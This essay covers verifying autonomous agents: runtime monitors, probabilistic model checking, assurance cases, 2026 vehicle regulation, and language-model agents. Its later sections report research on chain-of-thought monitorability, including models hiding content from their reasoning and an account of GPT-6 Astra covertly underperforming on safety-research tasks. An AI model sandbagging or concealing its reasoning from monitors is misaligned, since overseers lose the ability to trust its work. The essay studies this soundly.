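Engineers can't confirm every assumption before a system goes into service. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang et al., 2016) points out that assumptions about a system's surroundings can't be confirmed until those surroundings are fixed. It proposes verifying the guarantees beforehand and checking the assumptions during use with a program called a runtime monitor.

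Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a monitor for the cruise control agent, whose faster check assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. The team wrote these assumptions as a trace expression, a formal description of which events may follow which. Software used this expression to generate both the simulated surroundings for the model checker and the monitor for the running car, so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumed. It raises an alarm whenever an event occurs that the expression does not allow at that point. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly reported that the assumption about safe acceleration had failed.

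An alarm about a violated assumption doesn't always mean the robot is in danger. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) includes the assumption that an obstacle on a walkway will still be there at the next step. If someone moves the obstacle, the walkway is clear and the robot is probably safer. But the specification ruled out this situation, so any guarantee based on that specification no longer applies.

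Dennis lists three possible responses to an alarm: record it for later analysis, hand control to a person, or enter a fail-safe mode. *Agents as Software* (2026), which concerns the reliability of software agents, bases its recommended response on whether the agent can still recover. If the agent has relied on out-of-date information but can still recover, the monitor can block its next action, update the information and have it plan again. If it can no longer recover, it should abort, restart or pass the problem on. A delivery robot could stop and take another reading if two sensors disagreed, but would need help if it had already knocked someone over. Stopping is not safe everywhere, so a car on a motorway would need a different fail-safe mode from a robot in a corridor.

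A system that monitors its assumptions may be able to operate safely in more places than its designers assumed. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports this for a system that monitored its assumptions about obstacles, but leaves obstacles that cross the system's path to future work.

### What a monitor can't detect

Luckcuck and colleagues' monitors read only the messages that the rover's components publish, so the team had to make the agent publish its beliefs before they could monitor it. The monitors had a negligible effect on the rover's speed in tests averaged over 30 runs. They check the components' guarantees but not their assumptions, which the team left out because most follow from another component's guarantee. The team acknowledges that if the surroundings violate an assumption, a monitor may report a broken guarantee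 even though the component isn't at fault.

Missed obstacles are a more basic problem. When the delivery robot's detector misses an obstacle, it sends the same message as it would for a clear path, so a monitor that reads only this message can't detect the mistake. A second sensor could, but a bumper would do so only after the robot had hit the obstacle.

The monitor's own input may also be wrong. Sokolsky and colleagues note that software libraries can change the format of data before it reaches the component that contains the monitor. They therefore add another check before deployment to show that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumptions.

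If a neural network supplies the beliefs, engineers may not know which of its mistakes matter. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks that the rest of the system would be safe with perfect perception, then computes the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the whole system safe (the "weakest assumption"). A monitor checks the outputs against this condition at runtime. For a delivery robot, mistaking a chair for a box might satisfy the condition, but reporting a clear path in front of a chair would not.

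### Adding probability

Theorems that assume perfect sensors don't apply to a detector that misses 2% of obstacles. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements that allow for errors. In their example, sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, and the proof would show that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. This would be hard to prove for long runs. If each reading independently has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about 36%, so the system would have to tolerate wrong readings. Even with such a proof, the agent could reach a bad state without believing it had.

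Probabilistic model checking can calculate such figures. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) describes it as automated reasoning about systems that operate under uncertainty. It can determine whether a system could violate a property and how likely a violation is.

*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents a BDI-style agent called LISA. Software translates the agent's program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Each state of the model contains the agent's current beliefs, the latest changes to them and its position in each plan. The programmer supplies the probabilities of perceptions and of the possible results of actions.

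If every plan has a different triggering condition, the agent never has to choose between plans. The model is then a Markov chain, in which fixed probabilities determine each step. Otherwise it is a Markov decision process, which also contains the agent's choices, and PRISM can calculate the lowest and highest probability of a bad outcome over all the choices the agent could make. While running, the agent can also query the model to predict the results of its options before it picks one.

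This is close to what Fisher and colleagues hoped for in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a check that the agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely than the others to end badly. Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two corridors (the numbers are again invented).

| Corridor | Chance of an obstacle | Chance that the detector misses it | Chance of an unsafe advance |
|---|---|---|---|
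| A | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| B, poorly lit | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The robot should choose corridor A, although obstacles are more common there. If the lights fail in corridor A and the detector misses 8% of obstacles, the true risk there rises to 0.8%, but the robot still chooses A unless someone updates the model. It passes the check because it chose the corridor it believed was safer. Probabilities let the agent take uncertainty into account, but they can be wrong just as its other beliefs can.

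The method has other drawbacks. Someone has to measure the probabilities, possibly for several kinds of lighting and weather. For the result of an action, LISA's programmer must also supply the mean and variance of the number of reasoning cycles before the result arrives. The model can also become very large. With n possible beliefs, there are up to 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ combinations of beliefs and changes, which is more than a million for ten beliefs, not counting the agent's positions in its plans.

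Izzo and colleagues kept the model small by having LISA store goals as beliefs and carry out all its selected plans at the same time. An explainer that needs to distinguish the agent's goals from its beliefs would have to get that information elsewhere.

Another option is to assign probabilities to beliefs. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) discusses a robot whose sonar measures the correct distance with a probability of 0.8 and is one unit too high or too low with a probability of 0.1 each. If the robot initially considers distances of 4, 5 and 6 equally likely, its degree of belief in 5 is 0.8 after a reading of 5. After a second, independent reading of 5, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.97. This robot uses a different kind of logic from a BDI agent, whose plans require a belief to be either present or absent. A BDI programmer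 could convert the probability into an ordinary belief, but would have to choose the minimum probability for doing so.

### What the agent's explanation contributes

Suppose the delivery robot hits a trolley and explains, "I believed the way was clear." If the explanation is faithful, the robot acted on a false belief, so investigators should examine its perception before its choice. The proof supports this by showing that the robot would not have advanced if it had believed the way was blocked.

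The explanation doesn't show why perception failed, because the agent's trace begins with the belief. To find out, investigators need records from the components that produced the belief.

| What the records show | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|
| The trolley isn't in the camera image | The camera or its position |
| The trolley is in the image, but the detector didn't report it | The detector or its threshold |
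| The detector reported the trolley, but the agent had no belief about it | The abstraction engine or the connection to the agent |
| The agent believed the way was blocked and the robot still advanced | The motors, or a difference between the program that ran and the one that the engineers checked |

A designer who wants useful accident reports should therefore store the sensor data along with the agent's beliefs, and timestamp both with the same clock. The rover in the nuclear store would need this too. If its agent were asked why the rover left waypoint 5, it could faithfully answer that the rover had arrived there and inspected the waypoint, and that it had no belief about dangerous radiation. It would give the same answer if the sensor had failed to take a reading, and only the sensor's own log would show that the reading was missing.

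## What does this add to the case for approving a system for use?

An authority that approves a car or an aircraft has to judge the whole machine, so proofs about the agent and evidence about the sensors must fit into one argument. Engineers call this argument an assurance case. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define it in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* as a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use with respect to stated concerns such as safety or security. The top claim might be that an aircraft is safe enough to fly over farmland, supported by narrower claims that each need evidence.

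### The missing pilot

In the safety arguments that *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes, engineers assume that the pilot has good intentions. If software replaces the pilot, they can no longer rely on that assumption or on several others that nobody had written down.

Fisher and colleagues give examples about pilots, who want to live and so won't crash on purpose. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and they recognise some noises as bad without having heard them before. They would notice if a wing came off, so no regulation requires them to keep checking that both wings are attached. After an engine exploded on one flight, the crew received many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely.

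A proof about the agent's choices can replace the assumption about good intentions. The other assumptions concern knowledge and perception, and each requires the agent to have suitable beliefs and plans, and often a sensor. For example, if an aircraft lost a wing and its agent had no beliefs about wings, the agent could keep choosing manoeuvres that require both wings and still pass every check of its choices.

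Conventional safety assessment often assumes that engineers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list won't change while the system is in use. In slides from 2021, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher argues that this doesn't work for critical systems in uncertain surroundings, and that engineers should verify how and why the system makes its decisions. Verifying decisions solves only part of the problem, because engineers who overlook a hazard will probably leave it off the model checker's list of perceptions too.

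### A small assurance case

To show that its unmanned aircraft is acceptably safe from head-on collisions, a company could write an assurance case with one claim each about choice, belief, control and hardware.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice: whenever the agent believes an aircraft is approaching head-on, it chooses to turn right | Model checking of the agent's program | Whether the belief is true |
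| Belief: when an aircraft approaches head-on, the agent believes this in time to turn | Measured miss rates and delays of the detector | Weather and aircraft types missing from the tests |
| Control: when the agent chooses to turn right, the autopilot steers the aircraft through the turn | Mathematical analysis and simulation | Differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one |
| Hardware: the engine and control surfaces do what the autopilot commands | Test flights and inspections | Wear after the tests |

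*Verifying Autonomous Systems* similarly matches evidence to the agent, the control system and the hardware. Fisher's slides add practical tests of the whole system. He calls only the result about the agent's decisions certain, but notes that whole-system tests often give users and regulators more confidence.

The four claims don't quite establish the top claim. The company must also show that a right turn prevents the collision, which depends on what the other aircraft does. And it needs reasons to trust the model checker, a problem that Fisher and colleagues list among the challenges for regulators.

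Some invented numbers show what the proof contributes. Suppose the detector fails to report 1 in 1,000 oncoming aircraft in time, the autopilot fails in 1 turn in 10,000, and the hardware fails in 1 in 100,000. If the agent always chooses correctly, the chance that the aircraft fails to turn is at most

0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00111,

or about 1 in 900. If a fault in the plans also made the agent choose wrongly in 1 encounter in 500, the limit would rise to 0.00311, or about 1 in 320. The proof rules out that extra risk. To reduce the remaining risk substantially, the company would have to improve the detector.

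### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues' certification framework divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The rational agent described in the earlier sections covers the upper two.

| Layer | What it handles | Example in an aircraft | Main ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous adjustment to the surroundings | Autopilot | Simulation, testing and analysis of the control system |
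| Rules | Normal situations, for which explicit rules exist | Rules of the Air | Model checking, mathematical proof, testing and monitoring during use |
| Principles | Unusual situations, in which no rule applies or the system may need to break one | Airmanship | Model checking of the agent's program |

Some systems need only the lower two layers. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can switch itself off if it gets stuck or overheats. Programs that trade shares could in theory use principles in a market crash, but they probably trade too fast for that kind of reasoning.

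The principles layer is the hardest to approve. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it, and formal methods for it were still at an early stage. One example they give is a proof that an unmanned aircraft's agent chooses the least bad of its available plans.

Engineers can work out what to check by starting from the licence that a person would need for the same job. If the licence requires physical skill, simulations can test whether the software has it. A written exam is less useful, because a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. Assessors would have to put the program in situations that require the knowledge, or prove that it always follows the relevant rule.

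A licence may also depend on how the system ranks its priorities. For example, a drone that is about to crash should enter a forbidden but unpopulated area rather than come down on a town. Assessors can verify these priorities if the program stores them explicitly, but otherwise have to rely on test scenarios. The explicit priorities of a rational agent are therefore useful even if no one asks it for an explanation.

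Regulators would have to supply much of the detail. Fisher and colleagues want them to regulate high-level decisions as well as sensors and physical operation, and to write requirements that engineers can divide among a system's components. The requirements should cover the rules a system must obey, what it should achieve overall and what it must never do, even where this would be obvious to a person. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave some patients doses hundreds of times too high in the 1980s. Such a machine should never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it.

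They also ask regulators to specify how busy the system will be. An automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts in the air by grounding every aircraft. A limit on how long aircraft may wait for take-off would rule this out. The search robot similarly needed a second property to show that it would search.

### Turning a rule for people into a formal property

People who write rules for pilots and drivers expect readers to interpret them. Software can translate some English requirements into logic, but Fisher and colleagues report that one such tool, ARSENAL, has trouble with different ways of expressing negation. They see no hope of getting a complete and consistent specification by running existing tools on existing standards. Engineers therefore translate rules by hand, which can change their meaning.

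A British rule forbids aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. The property in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* is that an agent which believes it is taxiing also believes it has clearance. This is stricter than the rule because it applies wherever the aircraft is. But it is weaker in other ways. It requires only that the agent believe it has permission, and a misheard radio message could produce that belief. It also doesn't specify when the controller gave the clearance or for which route. If the program never deleted yesterday's clearance, the agent could taxi today without asking and still satisfy the property.

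The rule about head-on traffic applies only if there is "danger of collision", which a pilot has to judge. The formal version requires a right turn whenever the agent believes an object is approaching. So either the aircraft turns for every oncoming object, however distant, or a programmer decides how close an object must be before the agent receives this belief. The proof doesn't cover that threshold, so a regulator would need to examine it as well as the formula.

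### When may an agent break a rule?

A car may have to drive on the wrong side of the road to get around an obstacle. If a regulator lists the acceptable reasons for doing so, engineers can turn the list into a property. For example,

□(A cross_line ⇒ (B lane_blocked ∧ B other_lane_clear))

means that the car crosses the line only if it believes its own lane is blocked and the other one is clear. The list may differ between countries. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they were writing, didn't allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations.

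*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can decide whether to comply with a norm, an explicit rule that it can break but faces a penalty for breaking. In the paper's example, an agent has to get to work and can walk, drive, use public transport or share a ride. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or face a fine.

The programmer turns this norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. A link in the plan for using public transport triggers this goal while the agent can still buy a ticket. The programmer then adds valuings (here, properties such as speed and cost) and rules for comparing them. The agent chooses an available plan if it prefers none of the other available plans.

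In the example, a ticket costs 1 and the expected cost of a fine, given the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor for how it values spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys it, but with a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, more than the expected fine, and the agent knowingly travels without one. The norm can also lead the agent to drive, if driving is cheaper than both the ticket and the expected fine. Without the norm in its program, the agent would use public transport without a ticket and not know that it was breaking a rule.

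The agent that dodges the fare has an explicit reason, but no transport company would accept it. The agent's choice also depends on which consequences the programmer has it compare. The plan for travelling without a ticket lists a loss of reputation among its consequences, but the printed rules compare only speed and cost. A regulator would probably want to limit which considerations can outweigh a safety rule, so that the agent can't treat a fine as the price of ignoring the rule.

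The method has trouble with norms that forbid a situation rather than an action, because BDI platforms don't normally look ahead to check whether a plan will lead to that situation. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to it, so "don't be on a train without a ticket" becomes "don't board without a ticket". This is harder for many safety rules. For example, two aircraft can get too close without either taking an action that a programmer could have forbidden in advance. Winikoff and colleagues also leave explanations that mention norms to future work.

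### Recorded reasons after an accident

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This recorder would continuously store sensor data and the relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out why a robot caused an accident as well as how.

Fisher and colleagues describe two cars that break the speed limit for different reasons. One has a false belief about the limit, while the other believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A recorder that stored only speed, steering and braking might contain the same data for both. If it also stored beliefs and goals, investigators could check the first car's map or its recognition of road signs. For the second car, they would ask whether the danger was real and whether the law allowed the car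 to speed.

Fisher and colleagues report that most car manufacturers already plan to use a tamper-protected trip recorder, whose data can help decide who is liable. If the recorder also stored the car's reasons for its choices, those reasons would come from software made by the manufacturer, which might itself face a claim. Investigators would therefore need sensor data to check the reasons against.

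IEEE 7001 is an international engineering association's standard for grading how transparent autonomous systems are. Fisher and colleagues say the draft defines measurable levels that assessors can test. The published standard has separate scales from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. On the scale for users, level 3 requires that users can ask the system why it has just done something, and level 4 requires that they can ask what it would do in a given situation.

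An explainer that works from a BDI trace is well suited to level 3. Level 4 is harder because it involves hypothetical questions, which Winikoff's contrastive method doesn't cover. A high transparency level also doesn't mean that the system's reasons are good. The rubble robot that expected the wall to fall on a survivor could still reach a high level by reporting that expectation.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

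A United Nations forum adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. However, the regulation for approving vehicles, draft Regulation 185, follows a longer procedure. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the relevant agreement of the draft on 30 July, and more than a fifth of them would have to object within six months to stop it. The regulation is therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

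Manufacturers will have to show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this approach as outcome-focused. The rules require each manufacturer to have a system for managing safety and a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, but don't prescribe fixed test procedures. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests.

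A manufacturer could include a proof about its agent's choices in such a safety case, but would not have to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the guidance that would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison with a human driver, as long as they explained their method. The guidance would not rank any approach above the others.

The rules also require vehicles to store data for oversight. UN News describes this data as safety-relevant, but it need not include the system's beliefs and goals. An investigator might therefore learn that a car was speeding but not what the system believed the speed limit was.

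Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This test doesn't distinguish between infractions the vehicle commits knowingly and those it commits by mistake.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, sets out draft principles for judging safety. They set the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which the government considers higher than that of average drivers. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final principles are to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

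The government considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. It expects Britain to have too few self-driving vehicles in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures would not be available in time to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft therefore lists behaviours that a vehicle can demonstrate before authorisation, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather.

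These reasons also support checking an agent's choices instead of waiting for a record of crashes. But assessors can observe what an agent does without knowing why, so a car that slows down near schools only to save fuel could pass a driving assessment.

One principle that relates more closely to the agent's reasons is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design and recognise those limits. Engineers could prove that whenever the agent believes it is about to exceed a limit, it intends to stop safely, and test separately whether it recognises the limit in time. The government also considered a principle on explainability but left it out because it thought other parts of the regulatory system could deal with it better.

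It is also hard to define a careful and competent driver, and an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. *Automated vehicles* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane keeping, uses as its benchmark a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is more precise, but it still describes how well someone drives, not what they believe or intend.

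Records of outcomes can be persuasive once a company has enough of them. The British government, for example, cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless cars in the United States. Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. A proof about an agent's choices can't replace such a record, but it could help a company that doesn't have one yet.

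Regulators already allow for proofs about conventional software. Aviation has had guidance on using formal methods for certification since 2011, and IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, recommends these methods at all but the lowest safety level. But there seems to be no public example of an autonomous system whose approval relied on verified reasons. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the autonomous systems they used to illustrate their framework were unlikely to be certified then. A manufacturer may since have included such a proof in a confidential safety case, but neither the UN rules nor the British draft principles appear to require one.

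## Does the approach work for agents that learn or run on language models?

So far, the agents that made the decisions followed plans that a programmer had written. Many newer agents instead run on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. They can also answer "why did you do that?", usually in better English than a BDI agent.

Suppose two delivery robots stop in a corridor, and both explain that they believed the way was blocked. The first runs a BDI agent, whose interpreter selected the plan for stopping because a stored belief satisfied that plan's context condition. If an engineer removes the belief and runs the cycle again, the robot advances. The second runs on a language model, which turned camera data and instructions into a command to stop and later generated the explanation. That explanation may describe what led to the command, or it may only be a likely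 thing to write about a robot that has stopped.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the choice, because it becomes part of the input for whatever the model produces next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out when such reasoning is faithful. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, the influence must run

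P → C → A,

with no shortcut from P to A. In a BDI agent, sensor data can affect the choice of plan only through the agent's beliefs, so the design rules out the shortcut. A language model still has the prompt as input when it produces the answer, so only experiments can show how much of the influence bypasses the written reasoning.

### Hints and planted errors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to prompts and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint's influence. The share that did was often below 20%. The models in those tests are now old, and later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a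 model's score better than size did.

A model can leave out a hint and still depend on the rest of what it writes. Jia and Mu (2026) tested that dependence directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps and altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted the later steps and had the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the model's final answer was wrong. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google.

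| Test | Correct answers before any change | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators in the mathematics questions but sentences in the others, so the table mixes two kinds of alteration. They therefore also altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic questions of BIG-Bench Hard. The error spread in 64.5% of those cases, about 16 times the rate for the same kind of change in GSM8K, so the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of alteration.

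Other work also suggests that models depend on written reasoning mainly when they need it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

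But a correct answer after an altered step doesn't prove that the original step was useless. The right number was still in the question, and the model may have used it without commenting on the mistake. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and the one trained specially for reasoning carried fewer errors forward. They also distinguish their measure from full faithfulness, because an answer can depend on the written steps even if those steps omit something else that influenced it.

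To show that an agent acts for the right reasons, engineers need a proof that covers every combination of perceptions, like the one for the cruise control agent. Testing a sample of questions shows only how often the text and the choice are connected.

### What newer models leave unwritten

If models depend on written reasoning mainly for tasks that are hard for them, that reasoning should become less informative as the models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found signs of this. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening.

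In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

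*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), measured how well models work without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Models worked better without one after some changes to the network's architecture and when they had lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers expect the chain of thought to become a less reliable guide as models become more intelligent.

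The trend may be hard to avoid because developers want models that predict text well. Draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that each improvement in prediction also helps models work without written reasoning. The computing power that long written reasoning requires has a similar effect. The Russian business site Инк describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote less. The small model was easier to check but needed more computing power.

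However, these tests show what models can do, and a model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write down its real reasons. Wang, Low and colleagues call their two measures imperfect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that people or programs detect misbehaviour better when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. It also found that leading models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

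A language model's chain of thought can reveal too little to explain its behavior. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of a coding test with matched tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task description presented the work as improving AI capabilities, but about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse.

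The test shows that the description made a difference, but not why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggests that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. If a BDI agent had behaved this way, an investigator could have checked which plan it selected and whether the plan's condition mentioned safety research. Williams's explanation of Astra's behavior remains a guess until further experiments test it.

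### Keeping the final choice in a symbolic agent

Engineers can use a learned model without letting it make the final decision. Which guarantees survive depends on the job they give it.

A learned planner can propose options for a BDI agent to choose from. Fisher has already divided the work this way with conventional planning software. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he mentioned robots with a "governor", a component that assesses whether a proposed action is safe or ethical before the robot carries it out. To check the BDI agent, engineers can replace the planner with a program that returns options with random labels, just as they replace sensors with random perceptions. If each of three options can carry any combination of four warnings, there are 16 possibilities per option and 16³, or 4,096, in total. A successful check shows that the agent chooses correctly among the labelled options,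 whatever the planner proposes.

The check doesn't show that the labels are true. If a learned planner labels its own plan "no risk to people", that label is just more of the planner's output and has the same weakness as a stated reason. Having a separate program work out the labels from the plan's steps would be safer, but engineers must have already described what those steps do. The agent also can't choose a better option that the planner never proposed.

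In another design, the language model only handles the wording. Winikoff and colleagues cite ChatBDI, which connects language models to BDI agents through KQML, a standard language for messages between agents. If the model only translates the agent's reasons into English, it can't affect the agent's choices, so every proof about those choices still holds.

A language model's wording can still be unfaithful to the trace. Suppose the explainer in the coffee example passes on two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The language model might add that this card was closer, which sounds sensible but isn't in the trace. Koeman and colleagues' hand-written dictionary can't add reasons in this way, though its sentences are stiffer. A designer who prefers the language model could display the original factors next to its version.

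Translating what people type into messages for the agent carries more risk. In KQML, a "tell" message changes the receiver's beliefs, and an "achieve" message asks it to bring something about. Suppose someone types "don't enter the lab until Ann is back", and the model translates this as a "tell" message that Ann is back. The agent now has a false belief and may enter the lab without violating any property that engineers have proved. Engineers would have to measure how often such mistranslations occur, as they do with sensor errors.

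Language models can also write the agent's plans. If they do so before the system goes into service, a model checker can examine the plans like any others, because they are ordinary program text. The proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote a plan, but it is harder to find out why the plan contains a certain step when there is no programmer who might remember the reason.

If a language model writes plans while the system is running, the earlier proof no longer applies because the program has changed, as with the Mars rover that replaces its own actions. Engineers can keep part of the guarantee by attaching a condition to each action and having the interpreter enforce it in every plan. If the interpreter blocks `accelerate` whenever the agent lacks the belief `safe`, no new plan can make the car accelerate without that belief. But such conditions can't guarantee that the agent achieves anything.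 For example, a new plan might send the search robot back and forth between two squares forever.

New plans may also use different names for the same belief, such as `path_free` instead of `way_clear`, so that rules and explanations no longer match. A fixed vocabulary would help. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) define one in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. It can record, for example, which beliefs motivated a desire and which desire an intention fulfils. They gave it to language models to test whether it helped them detect contradictions and describe mental states coherently. They also connected it to SEMAS, a rule-based platform that converts statements in this vocabulary into the beliefs of a running agent. The statements help select actions only in SEMAS. When a language model fills in the same terms, it produces a well-organised description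 that could still be false.

| Job of the learned model | Proofs about the agent's choices | Explanations from the trace | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes options | Hold for every combination of labels checked | Cover the choice, but not why the planner proposed those options | Whether the labels are true |
| Words the agent's reasons | Hold | Are faithful until the model rewords them | Whether the wording adds or omits reasons |
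| Writes plans before the check | Hold for the finished program | Work as usual | Whether the plans are sensible |
| Writes plans during use | Hold only for conditions that the interpreter enforces | Work if the plans use the known belief names | Whether the agent still achieves its goals |

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

When a learned model makes the final choice, investigators have no stored intention to look up, but they can still test what the choice depended on.

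Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it acts to bring that outcome about, so it would have no need to act this way if the outcome were already guaranteed. They use this definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

For example, suppose the earthquake robot that knowingly lifts a dangerous beam scores 10 points if the rubble is cleared, loses 1 for the effort of lifting, and loses nothing if someone is hurt.

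| Situation | Score for lifting | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is guaranteed | 9 | 0 |
| The rubble will be cleared anyway | 9 | 10 |
| The survivor will be injured anyway | 9 | 0 |

If the rubble were guaranteed to be cleared anyway, the robot would have no reason to lift, so it intended to clear the rubble. It would still lift if the injury were guaranteed, so it did not intend the injury. This fits the ordinary meaning of "intend", but the right-reasons standard also forbids harm that the agent foresees as a side effect. Investigators would therefore need a separate test of what the robot expected. For example, they could have it choose where to send a medical team and see whether it picks the spot where the wall will fall.

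Engineers know what they rewarded during training, but the trained network may behave as if it had a different goal. To support a claim that the agent acts for the right reasons, a causal test would have to use the goals that actually guide the agent and establish what it expects. Testing would also have to cover the situations the agent will meet in service, because one successful test shows only why it acted as it did in that situation.

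Policy graphs are another way to ascribe intentions to a learned policy, the rule by which a trained agent picks its actions. Researchers watch many runs and describe each moment by a few chosen facts, such as "parcel on board" and "lift open". Each combination of facts becomes a point in the graph. Arrows between points show which actions the agent took, how often, and where they led. The researchers then propose a goal and calculate how likely the agent is to reach it from each point. If the probability is above a set threshold, they ascribe to the agent an intention to reach that goal.

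Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel and facing an open lift, and that it delivers the parcel in 90% of runs. With a threshold of 80%, the graph supports attributing to it an intention to deliver. But if the robot also scrapes the wall in 95% of those runs, the same calculation would support attributing an intention to scrape the wall. The graph shows what the agent reliably brings about, which may be an aim, a side effect or a habit. Ward and colleagues' test could help, because a robot whose parcel had already been delivered would have no reason to make the trip.

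The facts in the graph also come from the researchers. A point labelled "obstacle ahead" means that there was an obstacle, but the network may have reacted to a shadow next to it. To claim that the network acts for the right reasons, the researchers would have to change only the obstacle and show that the behaviour changes as the graph predicts. They would also have to show that the graph holds in situations missing from the recorded runs.

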